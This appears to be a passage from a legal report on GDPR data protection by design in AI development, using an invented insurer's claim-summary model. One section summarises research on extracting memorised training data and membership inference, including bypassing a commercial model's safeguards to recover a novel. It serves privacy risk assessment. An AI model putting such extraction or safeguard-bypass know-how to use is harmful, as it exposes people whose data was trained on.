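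The insurer has the most influence over the annotation firm. It can write design requirements into the firm's contract, such as allowing annotators to view redacted files only on the insurer's platform and forbidding them to copy the files. If the firm asked to keep labelled examples to improve its software, the insurer would have to refuse or treat this as a disclosure to a separate controller, which would need its own legal basis. The insurer has less influence over the cloud company, whose standard terms it may have to accept, but it can compare providers, choose the storage settings and obtain a current list of sub-processors.

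An organisation that plans to fine-tune a downloadable model may have no contract with the model's developer beyond the licence. In that case, before fine-tuning, it should compare several models, read what their developers have published about the training data, and test whether its preferred model reveals personal data.

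## Which data in an AI project are personal data?

The duty of data protection by design covers every part of an AI project that uses personal data, which usually includes much more than the training files. At the invented insurer, the annotators' labels, the search index and the handlers' questions can all contain information about claimants. The most disputed question is whether the model's weights do too.

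### The identifiability test

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explain how to check whether information relates to a person and whether someone can identify that person. They are still a draft, and the EDPB invited public comments on them until 30 October 2026.

Information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect. A medical report is about the patient. A car's service record also relates to the mechanic if the garage uses it to judge the mechanic's productivity. Taxi location data collected to plan routes relate to the drivers if the data also show when the drivers take breaks.

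Identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. In one EDPB example, an advertising company recognises visitors across websites by the characteristics of their devices. It has identified these visitors because it can choose adverts for each of them.

Because the GDPR counts only the "means reasonably likely to be used", the likelihood of identification need not be zero for data to be anonymous, but it must be insignificant. Under the Court of Justice's case law, a method does not count if it is impossible, takes a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour, or is against the law. The EDPB adds several qualifications:

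- A ban in a contract is not a legal prohibition, though it can support technical measures.
- A legal prohibition carries less weight if there is evidence that people are likely to ignore it.
- A controller should not assume that nobody would want to identify the people in its data.
- A company that lacks the skill to identify someone may still be able to hire a firm that has it.

Whether data are personal can change over time. The EDPB expects AI, especially agents that carry out long tasks on their own, to make scattered information easier to find and combine. If identification becomes likely enough, anonymous data become personal data again, and whoever controls their processing is accountable for it.

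The EDPB uses three criteria to test whether a dataset is anonymous. No record may contain a unique combination of details, nobody may be able to link the records to other data about the same person, and nobody may be able to infer something specific and meaningful about an individual from that individual's data. A dataset that meets all three is safely anonymous, while one that fails any of them needs further analysis.

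Totals can also reveal personal data when combined with other information. In the EDPB's example, a company publishes that its engineers earn a total of €550,000 a year. An internal report shows that there are six engineers, and that five of them are in a team whose salaries total €480,000. Anyone with both the published total and the report can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

The invented insurer's files would usually fail the first criterion even without names.

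### From claim files to the assistant's answers

The same test applies to everything the project produces.

| Material | Personal data? | Example from the insurer's project |
|---|---|---|
| Raw files | Yes | Claim forms and medical reports |
| Free text without names | Usually | A note about a baker who was hit outside the station |
| Labels | Yes, if they describe an identifiable person's file | "Injury possibly exaggerated" |
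| Embeddings | Usually, if the source text contains personal data | The index that finds similar past claims |
| Prompts | Often | A handler's question about a claimant |
| Outputs | Yes, if they concern an identifiable person | A summary of a claim |
| Inferences | Yes, once applied to an identifiable person | A prediction that a claimant will sue |
| Model weights | Disputed | The fine-tuned model |

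Free text is difficult to anonymise because people can be recognised from their stories. The EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if the anonymisation works for everyone in it. If even one person is still recognisable, the controller must treat the entire dataset as personal data unless it handles the anonymous part separately.

A label in a dataset can be personal data about two people. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a label used to mark a claimant's injury as exaggerated is the claimant's personal data. If the labelling platform records who applied the label, it is also the annotator's personal data.

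Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that software can find similar passages. Human readers cannot interpret them, but according to the EDPB's opinion on AI models, encoded information can still relate to a person, and software may be able to recover it. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that exactly reconstructed 92% of passages of 32 tokens (words or parts of words) from their embeddings. The insurer should therefore protect its search index as carefully as the files.

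If an insurer learns from thousands of files that whiplash claims take four months to settle on average, that general finding is not personal data. A prediction that a particular claimant's case will take four months is personal data, even if it turns out to be wrong. If an AI assistant invents an illness for a claimant, that false information is also personal data.

### Special category data, including what data reveal indirectly

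Article 9 covers data on health, racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. Article 10 separately restricts data on criminal convictions, which may appear in motor insurance claims.

When the Court of Justice decides what personal data reveal, it includes facts that someone could deduce from them. In a Lithuanian case, *OT* (C-184/20, 2022), it held that publishing the name of an official's spouse or partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), it held that a customer's order for medicines from an online pharmacy was health data, even if the medicines did not require a prescription and might have been for someone else.

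These rulings matter for claim files that contain no medical report. A bill for adapting a car to hand controls suggests a disability, and a claim for damage to a prayer room may indicate the claimant's religion. It is unclear how far this reasoning extends. Almost any detail about a person could support a guess about their health or beliefs, so a rule that covered every guess would make nearly all data special category data. A controller can reasonably start with the deductions an ordinary reader would make, but should also include those its AI system is likely to make.

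In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), which the EDPB cites, the Court considered sensitive and non-sensitive data that were collected together and could not be separated at the time of collection. A single sensitive item brings the whole of such a dataset under the Article 9 prohibition unless an exception applies. The invented insurer therefore has a strong reason to store medical reports separately from the start, so that it can leave them out of training.

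### EDPS v SRB: personal for one party but not another

Replacing names with codes may not have the same legal effect for everyone who handles the data. The leading case arose from the failure of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. After the bank's resolution in June 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors. It invited their comments and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte. According to the EDPS's pleading to the Court (2025), each comment carried an alphanumeric code associated with its author's identity. Only the SRB could match the codes to names.

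Some of the people affected complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The EDPS agreed, but the EU's General Court annulled its decision. On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU, in *Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as *EDPS v SRB*, set aside the General Court's judgment. According to heise online's *ECJ strengthens data protection*, it sent the case back to that court.

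The ruling has three main parts:

- Opinions relate to the people who express them. As the legal publisher SCL reports, the General Court had wanted the EDPS to examine the comments' content, purpose or effects first, and the Court of Justice held that this was unnecessary.
- Pseudonymised data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person", in the words quoted by Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*. If pseudonymisation really prevents the recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient.
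- The sender's duty to inform people depends on the sender's own position when it collects the data. The comments were personal data for the SRB at that time, so it had to name Deloitte as a recipient whatever Deloitte could do with them.

The Court accepted the SRB's argument about the definition of personal data but ruled against it on its own duty. The case concerned the separate regulation for EU institutions, but Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) notes that the Court called the two definitions of personal data essentially identical, so its findings also apply to the GDPR. *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach* (Chiara, 2025) interprets the judgment as confirming that the same data can be personal data for one holder but not for another.

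#### What follows for a developer who receives the data

Suppose the invented insurer sent coded claim records to a university laboratory that wanted to train its own model. If the laboratory decided independently what to do with the records and had no reasonable way to identify anyone, the records could be anonymous for the laboratory. It would then have no duty to apply data protection by design to them. The EDPB gives a similar example in which a hospital sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute.

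The coded files are personal data for the insurer, so they are also personal data for its annotation firm in India, even if the firm's annotators could not identify any claimant. The EDPB assesses a processor's data from the controller's perspective, because otherwise a controller could avoid the GDPR by outsourcing.

An independent recipient also has to consider who might receive the data next. If it is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who may be able to identify the people in them, the EDPB treats the data as personal for that transfer and for the new recipient. The data then also become indirectly personal for the first recipient. A laboratory that planned to publish its training set would have to consider everyone who might download it, including people who know the claimants. Publishing a model trained on the records could raise the same problem if the model had memorised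 some of them.

#### What the sender must still do

The insurer would still be the controller of the original files and of the coded copy it kept. It would need a legal basis for preparing and sharing the records, since turning personal data into anonymous data is itself processing. It would have to tell the people described in the files about the recipient. If it made the plan after collecting the files, Article 13 would require it to tell those people about the new purpose before going ahead.

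The EDPB also expects the sender to document how it anonymised the data and tested the result. The sender must not call the data anonymous or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable. Security is still important because whether the laboratory's records are personal data may depend on the insurer keeping its code table secret. If someone stole the table, the records could become personal data.

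### Should the GDPR say that the answer depends on the holder?

In its Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed writing this approach into the definition of personal data in Article 4(1). Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supports the idea and argues that the Council has strengthened the regulators by moving much of the reform into non-binding recitals and EDPB guidance. A company would find it easier to rely on a definition in the law than on guidance that the EDPB can revise.

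According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, the EDPB and EDPS objected to the proposed definition of personal data, saying that a definition should state what personal data are, not what they are not. They also opposed letting the Commission decide by implementing act when pseudonymised data stop being personal, because that would affect the scope of the whole law. The Council's first compromise removed both proposals, which the digital rights network EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

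Governments still wanted something on pseudonymisation in the law's articles, so the Council Presidency drafted a new Article 29a. According to the Council of the EU, an early version moved parts of Recitals 26 and 28 into the article and required the EDPB to issue an opinion on how to apply pseudonymisation and anonymisation. By June 2026 the Presidency had added the main point of *EDPS v SRB*, that pseudonymisation may prevent people other than the controller from identifying anyone.

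In its June note, the Council of the EU's Presidency conceded that a "subjective" definition could simplify matters and relieve companies of some obligations. It still rejected one because the law's application would then depend on each organisation's capabilities and internal arrangements. Supervision would become more complex, and people could lose safeguards. If a claimant asked whether a company held her data, the answer might depend on what the company had chosen to find out.

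The objection is weaker than it looks, because the Court's ruling already makes the answer depend on who holds the data, and so does the Presidency's own article. The Presidency's approach can set limits, however. Cornelißen reports that the Council's October position leaves the definition unchanged and contains the pseudonymisation article, now numbered 25a. Under that article, pseudonymised data are not personal for a third party that cannot identify the person, but passing them to someone who can is processing of personal data. Processors always remain under the GDPR. These limits closely match the EDPB's draft guidelines and would give a developer who buys pseudonymised training data a clearer rule, but for now the article is only a negotiating position.

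### Does a model contain personal data?

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that storing a language model does not involve storing personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and turns the relationships between them into numerical weights. In the authority's view, neither the tokens nor the weights carry the kind of identifier, such as an IP address, that the Court of Justice had treated as personal data in earlier cases. The authority also argued that a model might produce a correct statement about someone by combining likely words, so the statement does not prove that the model stored the fact. It added that extracting training data from a model may take disproportionate effort or be illegal.

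The authority accepted that training on personal data must comply with the GDPR, and that people have rights over a system's inputs and outputs. But it concluded that those rights do not extend to the model itself, and that unlawful training does not make it unlawful to use the finished model.

The EDPB took a different view in its opinion of December 2024. It considers that training can leave information "absorbed" in a model's parameters, in mathematical form, and that it may be possible to get that information out. The form of storage does not settle the question. A model designed to provide personal data from its training, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous. For other models, authorities must decide case by case. The likelihood of both of the following must be insignificant for every person in the training data:

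- that someone extracts their personal data directly from the model
- that someone obtains their personal data through queries, deliberately or by accident.

A controller that claims its model is anonymous has to support the claim with evidence of how it chose and prepared the training data, what it did to reduce memorisation and how the model performed against known attacks. If it cannot, an authority may find that it has breached the accountability principle. The required testing depends on who can access the model, because a public model has an unknown number of users with unknown methods, whereas only a company's employees can reach an internal one.

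The Hamburg argument from tokens is not persuasive. A compressed file of names isn't readable either, but it is personal data for anyone who can open it. The argument about effort is stronger, because identifiability under the GDPR depends on the effort required. But that effort depends on what a given model has memorised and who can test it, so the argument can't show that language models in general contain no personal data.

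For the invented insurer, the dispute affects both the model it downloads and the one it makes. If the downloaded model contains personal data, the EDPB expects the insurer to check appropriately that the developer did not train it unlawfully. If the model is anonymous, unlawful training should not affect its later use.

### What researchers have recovered from models

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, tested GPT-2, whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters. They checked 1,800 outputs that they suspected were memorised and found that 604 reproduced training data. Some contained private individuals' names and contact details, and the model had memorised some passages that appeared in only one document. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, recovered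 more than 10,000 distinct training passages from ChatGPT for about $200 in queries, an effort that is hard to call disproportionate.

More recent studies have measured memorisation with books, because researchers can compare a model's output with a known text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) found that the largest models had not memorised most of the books tested, but that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some almost completely. For 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, it had at least an even chance of reproducing a 50-token excerpt when given the text just before it.

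*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on four commercial models of undisclosed size. The researchers recovered 76.8% of the same novel near-verbatim from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. After bypassing safeguards, they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 4% from GPT-4.1. Safeguards on outputs can therefore hide memorised text without removing it, which supports the EDPB's decision to assess direct access to a model separately from queries.

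A model is more likely to memorise text that is repeated in its training data. A famous novel appears online many times, whereas a claim file normally appears once, so these percentages do not predict how many claimants' details a model would reveal. They do show that a model's weights can hold long passages, not only abstract relationships between words.

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training set. Membership alone can reveal something about a person. If a model was trained only on data from people with serious injuries, proof that a man's file was included would reveal that he had a serious injury.

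Membership inference attacks work poorly on large models trained on huge datasets. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several on models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found them barely better than guessing in most settings. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did beat guessing, using a method that takes much more computation. They trained many comparison models, of 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Under realistic conditions, however, their attack ranked a random training record above a random record from outside the training data less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

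Fine-tuning is riskier because the dataset is smaller and the model may see each record several times. An attack by Fu, Wang and colleagues scored about 0.9 on the same scale against fine-tuned models (*Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration*, 2024).

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain the difference. The researchers trained hundreds of models of 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated that each parameter can store about 3.6 bits. Models memorised individual examples until they reached this capacity, and then relied more on general patterns. If the estimate held for a model with 8 billion parameters, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes. The invented insurer's pilot of 5,000 files, at 10,000 characters each, would come to about 50 megabytes. The comparison is rough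 because the study did not fine-tune existing models, but it suggests that the model would have enough capacity to memorise the files. Training on a smaller dataset exposes fewer people, but the risk to each person may be higher.

The insurer should therefore treat its fine-tuned model as personal data unless its own tests show otherwise. It could give only claims handlers access and test the model against attacks that employees or intruders might realistically try. To publish the weights later as anonymous, it would have to show that anyone who downloaded them would have an insignificant likelihood of recovering data about any claimant.

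## How are the purpose, the legal basis and the amount of data settled?

A controller should settle the purpose first, because the legal basis and the necessary amount of data both depend on it. A team that collects data first will be tempted to write a purpose to fit what it collected.

### How specific must the purpose be?

Under Article 5, the controller must have a specified, explicit and legitimate purpose when it collects data. This is straightforward for a system with one known use. France's CNIL, which has published recommendations on AI development since 2024, considers that developing and deploying such a system generally serve the same purpose.

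The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list every use in advance, so the CNIL accepts a purpose that names the type of system and the functions it could technically perform. It considers "developing a generative AI" too vague, but would accept developing a large language model that can answer questions, translate and summarise text. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB tells authorities to expect some detail even at an early stage, such as whether the developer intends to sell the model or keep it in-house.

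A list of functions does very little to limit the data a developer can use, because almost any text helps a model learn to summarise or translate. For general-purpose models, most of the limits on data have to come from the legal basis and data minimisation.

The hypothetical insurer knows what it will use the model for, so it can state its purpose more precisely. The purpose could be to fine-tune a model that writes complete summaries of claim files for its own handlers. The insurer should also rule out other uses that the files would make possible, such as scoring claimants, detecting fraud or selling the model.

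Because the insurer collected the files to settle claims, it must also check that training is compatible with that purpose. Under Article 6(4), it must consider the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the consequences for people and the safeguards. Producing better summaries is closely linked to settling claims. A model that predicted which claimants would accept a low offer would be much harder to justify, because it would use people's files against their interests.

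### The three steps of legitimate interest

Article 6 offers six legal bases, and private AI developers most often rely on legitimate interest. Consent is difficult to obtain from millions of people, and anyone who gives it can withdraw it. A contract with the customer rarely provides a legal basis either. The hypothetical insurer has settled claims for years without a trained model, so it can hardly argue that training one is necessary to perform its policies.

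The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interest, adopted in final form on 10 November, require a controller to assess and document three conditions before it starts processing. Opinion 28/2024 applies the same conditions to AI models.

A **legitimate interest** must be lawful, clearly described and real. The EDPB accepts that developing a conversational assistant or a fraud detection system may qualify. Keeping files in case a future AI project needs them would be too speculative.

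Processing is necessary only if it serves the legitimate interest and no less intrusive method that would work just as well is reasonably available. Training on personal data is therefore unnecessary if a model trained without it would achieve the purpose. Authorities should look closely at the volume of data.

The controller balances its interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned, including their interest in controlling their own data. It considers how sensitive the data are, how many people they concern, what harm could follow and whether those people could reasonably expect their data to be used this way. A sentence about AI in a privacy policy does not by itself create that expectation. Benefits to those people count in the controller's favour.

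If the balance seems to go against the controller, it may add mitigating measures. The EDPB's suggestions for the development phase include:

- replacing names and email addresses with fake ones
- leaving a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and using it
- letting people opt out without giving a reason
- erasing data on request even where the GDPR would not require it
- letting people report that a model has reproduced their data
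- publishing more about the datasets than the law demands.

Only measures beyond the controller's existing duties count. This rule is hard to apply because Article 25 already requires effective measures. If a model can learn to summarise without real names, data minimisation already requires the insurer to remove them, so removing them does not count. An unconditional opt-out more clearly counts, because the GDPR's right to object has conditions.

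The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) use two examples to show when a developer can rely on legitimate interest. A company that collects voice recordings online to build a voice generator cannot do so if it takes no additional measures to protect the data or limit misuse. A developer of a text system generally can if it uses only freely accessible material that people have manifestly made public, respects copyright objections, limits memorisation, publishes its sources and makes it easy for people to exercise their rights.

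Legitimate interest is not enough for special category data, which also need an exception under Article 9. This is a serious obstacle for the invented insurer, because the details missing from its pilot summaries, such as earlier injuries, include health data. The exception for legal claims may cover using a medical report to settle the claim, but it is unlikely to cover training a model on that report afterwards.

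### What the Cologne court decided about Meta

In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied these tests to a very large training project. Meta planned to start training its AI on 27 May, using public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia asked for an injunction, which the court refused on 23 May.

The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative that was less intrusive. In balancing the interests, it relied on Meta's safeguards. Meta would use only posts that anyone could see, and users could object or make their posts private. Meta also said that the training data would not include unique identifiers such as users' names or email addresses. The court read the Article 9 prohibition narrowly for sensitive details about other people mentioned in posts.

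The decision gives only limited support for AI training. The court examined the facts summarily in urgent proceedings, so it did not give a final ruling on whether the training was lawful. It also did not refer any questions to the EU Court of Justice. The case did not concern private messages or test whether Meta had met its duty of data protection by design.

It also gives little help to a company with confidential files. Someone who publishes a post has at least chosen to let strangers read it, whereas a claimant sends an insurer documents to get a claim paid.

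### Why the right to object has to come before training

When a controller relies on legitimate interest, Article 21 lets people object on grounds relating to their particular situation. The controller must then stop using their data unless it can show compelling grounds that override their interests, or needs the data for legal claims.

A company can honour an objection at any time when the data is in an ordinary database, but it may be too late once a model has been trained on it. The EDPB acknowledges that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) welcomes this acknowledgement but criticises the guidelines for not always adjusting their demands to reflect it. For the right to object, the difficulty of deletion is a good reason to demand more before training, when removing a file is still easy.

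The controller has to design the project so that people can use their right to object. It needs to tell them early enough for them to respond. It also needs to be able to find their records, so it should keep the link between codes and names until the objection period has ended. Finally, it needs to keep a list of objections and apply it to every copy of the dataset and every later training run.

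Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, tries to influence such choices while a company can still change them. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes voluntary reviews of AI products before companies launch them in Europe. After reviewing Meta's plans, the regulator said in May 2025 that Meta had introduced a simpler objection form and a longer notice period.

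The invented insurer has its customers' addresses, so it could write to the customers in its chosen files six weeks before training and let them opt out without giving a reason. Witnesses are harder to reach. If contacting them individually would take disproportionate effort, the insurer might be able to publish the information instead, but it would still need a way to find the data of any witness who objected.

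### How much data is "necessary" if more always helps?

The EDPB explains that data minimisation forbids personal data that the purpose does not require. It does not forbid large datasets as such. The principle is hard to apply because more training data usually improves a model at least slightly, so a developer can always say that it needs more.

Opinion 28/2024 cites two advocates general whose views are stricter than the phrase "just as effectively" in the EDPB's necessity test, which seems to support the developer. Advocates general advise the Court of Justice without binding it. In *Huber* (2008), Poiares Maduro wrote that an alternative need not be the most effective, as long as it can "perform adequately". In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, Rantos wrote that it is not enough for the processing to be useful to the controller.

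A controller can satisfy both approaches by setting a performance target for the system in advance. A smaller dataset that reaches this target then achieves the purpose as effectively as a larger one.

A learning curve plots a model's error rate against the size of its training set, showing how much data is needed to reach a given error rate. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues found that error tends to fall as a power law of training set size in several fields, including translation and speech recognition. A common formula is E(n) = c + a × n^(−b), where n is the number of examples, c is the error that more data will not remove, and a and b describe the size and speed of the improvement.

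Suppose the insurer trains on samples of 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 files and counts how often the summaries omit an important detail. The results fit a curve with c = 2% and b = 0.5, so each quadrupling of the data halves the part of the error above 2%. The insurer can then predict the effect of more data without training on them:

| Training files | Details omitted | Extra files for each percentage point gained since the row above |
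|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (measured) | 6.0% | – |
| 20,000 (predicted) | 4.0% | 7,500 |
| 80,000 (predicted) | 3.0% | 60,000 |
| 320,000 (predicted) | 2.5% | 480,000 |
| 1,200,000 (predicted) | 2.3% | about 3.6 million |

If experienced handlers omit 4% of such details in their own summaries, the insurer could reasonably set 4% as its target and stop at about 20,000 files. It still has to justify that choice, because the curve only shows how much personal data each possible target would require. A hospital building a tool to detect drug interactions might have good reason to set a much lower target and use more data.

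An average can also hide poor results for some groups. If the summaries were good for car claims but bad for flood claims, the insurer should add flood claims rather than more claims of every type.

### Which sources and fields can go?

Before developers scrape data, the EDPB wants them to consider synthetic data, set precise collection criteria and exclude unsuitable sources. Unsuitable sources include sites used mainly by children and sites whose operators refuse scraping through technical signals such as a robots.txt file. Developers should also filter out unnecessary categories of data, such as bank transactions or locations, where they can separate them from the rest. The EDPB's guidelines do not cover an organisation's own records, but the same steps work for those records.

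The hypothetical insurer could make these cuts:

| Material | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Injury claims, including medical reports | Exclude the whole file | Health data, with no clear Article 9 exception |
| Assessors' reports on damage to property | Keep | Summaries depend on them |
| Handlers' notes on the progress of a claim | Keep after checking | Needed, but may contain stray personal remarks |
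| Names of claimants, witnesses and doctors | Replace with fake names | The model must tell people apart, not know who they are |
| Bank details and dates of birth | Remove | No use in learning to summarise |
| Suspicions of fraud | Remove | Serves a purpose that the insurer has ruled out |
| References to criminal convictions | Remove | Restricted by Article 10 |

The insurer would also apply the first cut to its pilot. Staff could write a few hundred fictional injury files to teach the model not to omit earlier injuries. These might work less well than real files, but the insurer can measure the difference before looking for a legal way to use more sensitive data.

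### Should users' conversations feed training by default?

A chatbot has to process a conversation to answer the user. Training the next model on that conversation is a separate purpose and isn't necessary for answering the user. Many providers of consumer chatbots have nevertheless used conversations for training unless the user turned this off.

A provider might defend such a default by arguing that Article 25(2) allows the data necessary for *each* specific purpose, and that training is one of its purposes. The EDPB's opinion gives this argument some support, since it treats an unconditional opt-out as a measure that can help justify relying on legitimate interest. But the shop finder example in the Board's 2020 guidelines on Article 25 weighs against the argument, because it requires an opt-in before a customer's location is reused for advertising.

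The defence is weaker still because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and beliefs, and leaving a default setting unchanged is not explicit consent to the use of such data. A provider that cannot reliably separate sensitive conversations from the rest should leave training off by default. Even with an opt-in, users also write about friends and relatives who have no say in the choice.

The insurer's handlers would also type in other people's data. The insurer should not use the handlers' questions for training by default, and it would need a legal basis for using a claimant's information even if the handler consented.

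### Using a model that someone else trained unlawfully

Opinion 28/2024 also considers what happens when a developer trains a model on personal data without a valid legal basis. An authority can fine the developer or order it to erase part of the dataset. If that is not possible, the authority may order erasure of the whole dataset or even the model, provided that this is proportionate. The effect on later use depends on the model and on who uses it:

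- If personal data remain in the model and the developer uses it, an authority decides case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful. An order to delete the data would also stop their later use.
- If personal data remain and another controller uses the model, that controller must have made an appropriate check that the training was lawful.
- If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the earlier breach should not make later processing of new data unlawful.

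When a company downloads a model, the check includes where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach. The EDPB expects a more thorough check where the risks are greater. If the company relies on legitimate interest, it must also consider any unlawful training when balancing the interests. A provider's declaration under the AI Act that a high-risk system complies with data protection law is relevant but not conclusive.

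This check may reveal little. Many developers publish only a general description of their training data, and the absence of a ruling may mean that nobody has investigated. The insurer should still record what it checked and why it chose its model. It should also build its assistant so that the model can be replaced if an authority later orders the developer to erase it.

The opinion covers only breaches of lawfulness and does not address how a developer's failure to meet its by-design duty would affect later users. National law may be stricter. The EDPB notes, for example, that Italy's data protection code bars the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

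### The proposed rules for AI

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would add an Article 88c to the GDPR stating that controllers may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, subject to the balancing test. It would also require safeguards, including an unconditional right to object.

In April 2026, the Presidency of the Council of the EU dropped the article from its draft. It reasoned that data protection authorities already accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI, that a rule for one technology did not belong in a technology-neutral law, and that an unconditional right to object might be hard to implement. In Joint Opinion 2/2026, the EDPB and EDPS had also considered a special provision unnecessary.

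The article returned in the Council's October position as Article 88bis. The main argument for it, given by Cornelißen, is that it would settle the legal dispute over relying on legitimate interest for training, as developers often do already. Helen McEntee, the Irish minister, said that the wider agreement would "simplify and streamline the EU's digital rulebook", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

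noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the change a "digital expropriation". The group argues that AI companies' commercial interests would generally override people's rights, even for decades-old data and for people who were never customers. It considers the safeguards empty because the provisions they refer to, Articles 21 and 24, apply anyway. The education unions' federation had objected to a leaked draft in September, in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026).

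noyb's claim that processing for AI would automatically be lawful goes too far if, as Cornelißen reports, the balancing test remains. In that case the article would mainly settle the first step, and a developer would still have to show necessity and a favourable balance. noyb is on firmer ground about the safeguards. By relying on the ordinary right to object, the Council's version gives people less than the Commission's did, because a developer could still refuse an objection on compelling grounds. The Council's text does apply that right whatever the legal basis, which Article 21 does not do today, but this adds little for training based on legitimate interest.

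The Omnibus would also create an Article 9 exception for special category data in AI development and operation. In their joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS supported the general aim but asked for clearer limits and safeguards. The Presidency of the Council of the EU, which said it was following that opinion, limited the exception to "incidental and residual" data, meaning data that the controller did not set out to process. Under the October text, a controller that finds such data must delete them or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

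The case for the exception is practical, since no filter catches every mention of an illness in a large collection of text. Under existing law, the EDPB's draft guidelines suggest that developers who scrape the web may be able to rely on *GC and Others* (2019). In that case, the Court of Justice adapted the Article 9 prohibition to what a search engine can actually do. The guidelines apply this reasoning only to scraped data, and it requires a case-by-case analysis.

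For the invented insurer, the exception could cover a note in a car claim mentioning that the driver was on crutches, if the insurer's filters had missed the note. The exception would not cover the medical reports, because the insurer knows its data includes them.

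## How are the data flows of an AI system mapped?

Leaving medical reports out of a training set does not remove them from an AI project, because they may also be in a search index, a log or a backup. A data flow map is a list or diagram of everywhere that personal data go. For each movement of data, it records:

- where the data come from and what they contain
- the purpose of moving them
- who holds them afterwards, and in which country
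- who else receives them
- when the holder will delete them.

Three articles of the GDPR are hard to comply with unless the controller knows how data flows through the system, though the GDPR does not require a diagram. Article 25 requires effective measures, and a controller cannot minimise, secure or delete a copy it does not know about. Article 30 requires a written record of processing activities that covers the purposes, the categories of people and data, the recipients, any transfers outside the EU and, where possible, the deletion deadlines and security measures. Under Article 35, an impact assessment must include a systematic description of the planned processing. Controllers also need to know the data flows to uphold people's rights, and the EDPS lists incomplete identification of the data as a risk to those rights.

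Some smaller organisations do not have to keep Article 30 records. According to APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, this exemption does not cover special category data, so even a physiotherapy practice with six staff would have to record how it processes patient notes.

An Article 30 record is usually too coarse for designing a system. It might describe a whole AI project in one line, such as "training a model on claim files", without mentioning any copies of those files. Engineers' data flow diagrams are more detailed. According to *Evaluating the Efficacy of LINDDUN GO for Privacy Threat Modeling*, they show processes, data stores, outside entities, the flows between them and trust boundaries, which separate areas with different levels of trust. Flows that cross a trust boundary, for example from a company to its contractor, need special attention. The diagrams don't normally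 show purposes or deletion dates, so a controller has to add them.

Suppliers can provide part of the map. In one example from the EDPB's 2020 guidelines, a company considering new customer management software makes the supplier match each processing activity to the company's purposes, so that the company can decide which functions to leave unused.

### The copies that ordinary maps miss

Data-flow maps of ordinary software mostly follow live data through a finished product. In an AI project, much of the copying happens earlier, while engineers prepare data and train the model. For example, an insurer preparing training data might select a claim file about a burst pipe.

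Staff export the file from the archive, extract the text from scanned letters and replace the real names with fake ones. An annotator then adds an example summary. The file now exists in five versions, including the original, and the table that matches real names to fake ones is another set of personal data. Engineers often keep the intermediate versions in case they need to repeat a step.

Next, engineers divide the files into a training set, a validation set for adjusting the training and a test set for measuring the result. If the claimant had made an earlier claim, her two files could end up in different sets, and engineers would have to apply any objection from her to both. Keeping all of one person's files in the same set makes them easier to find. It also makes the test fairer, because training on her other file can't raise the model's score.

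During training, the software regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. They let engineers resume after a crash or return to an earlier version that worked better. Each checkpoint may contain text the model had memorised by that point. If the insurer later retrained the model without the burst-pipe file, the old checkpoints would still have been trained on it.

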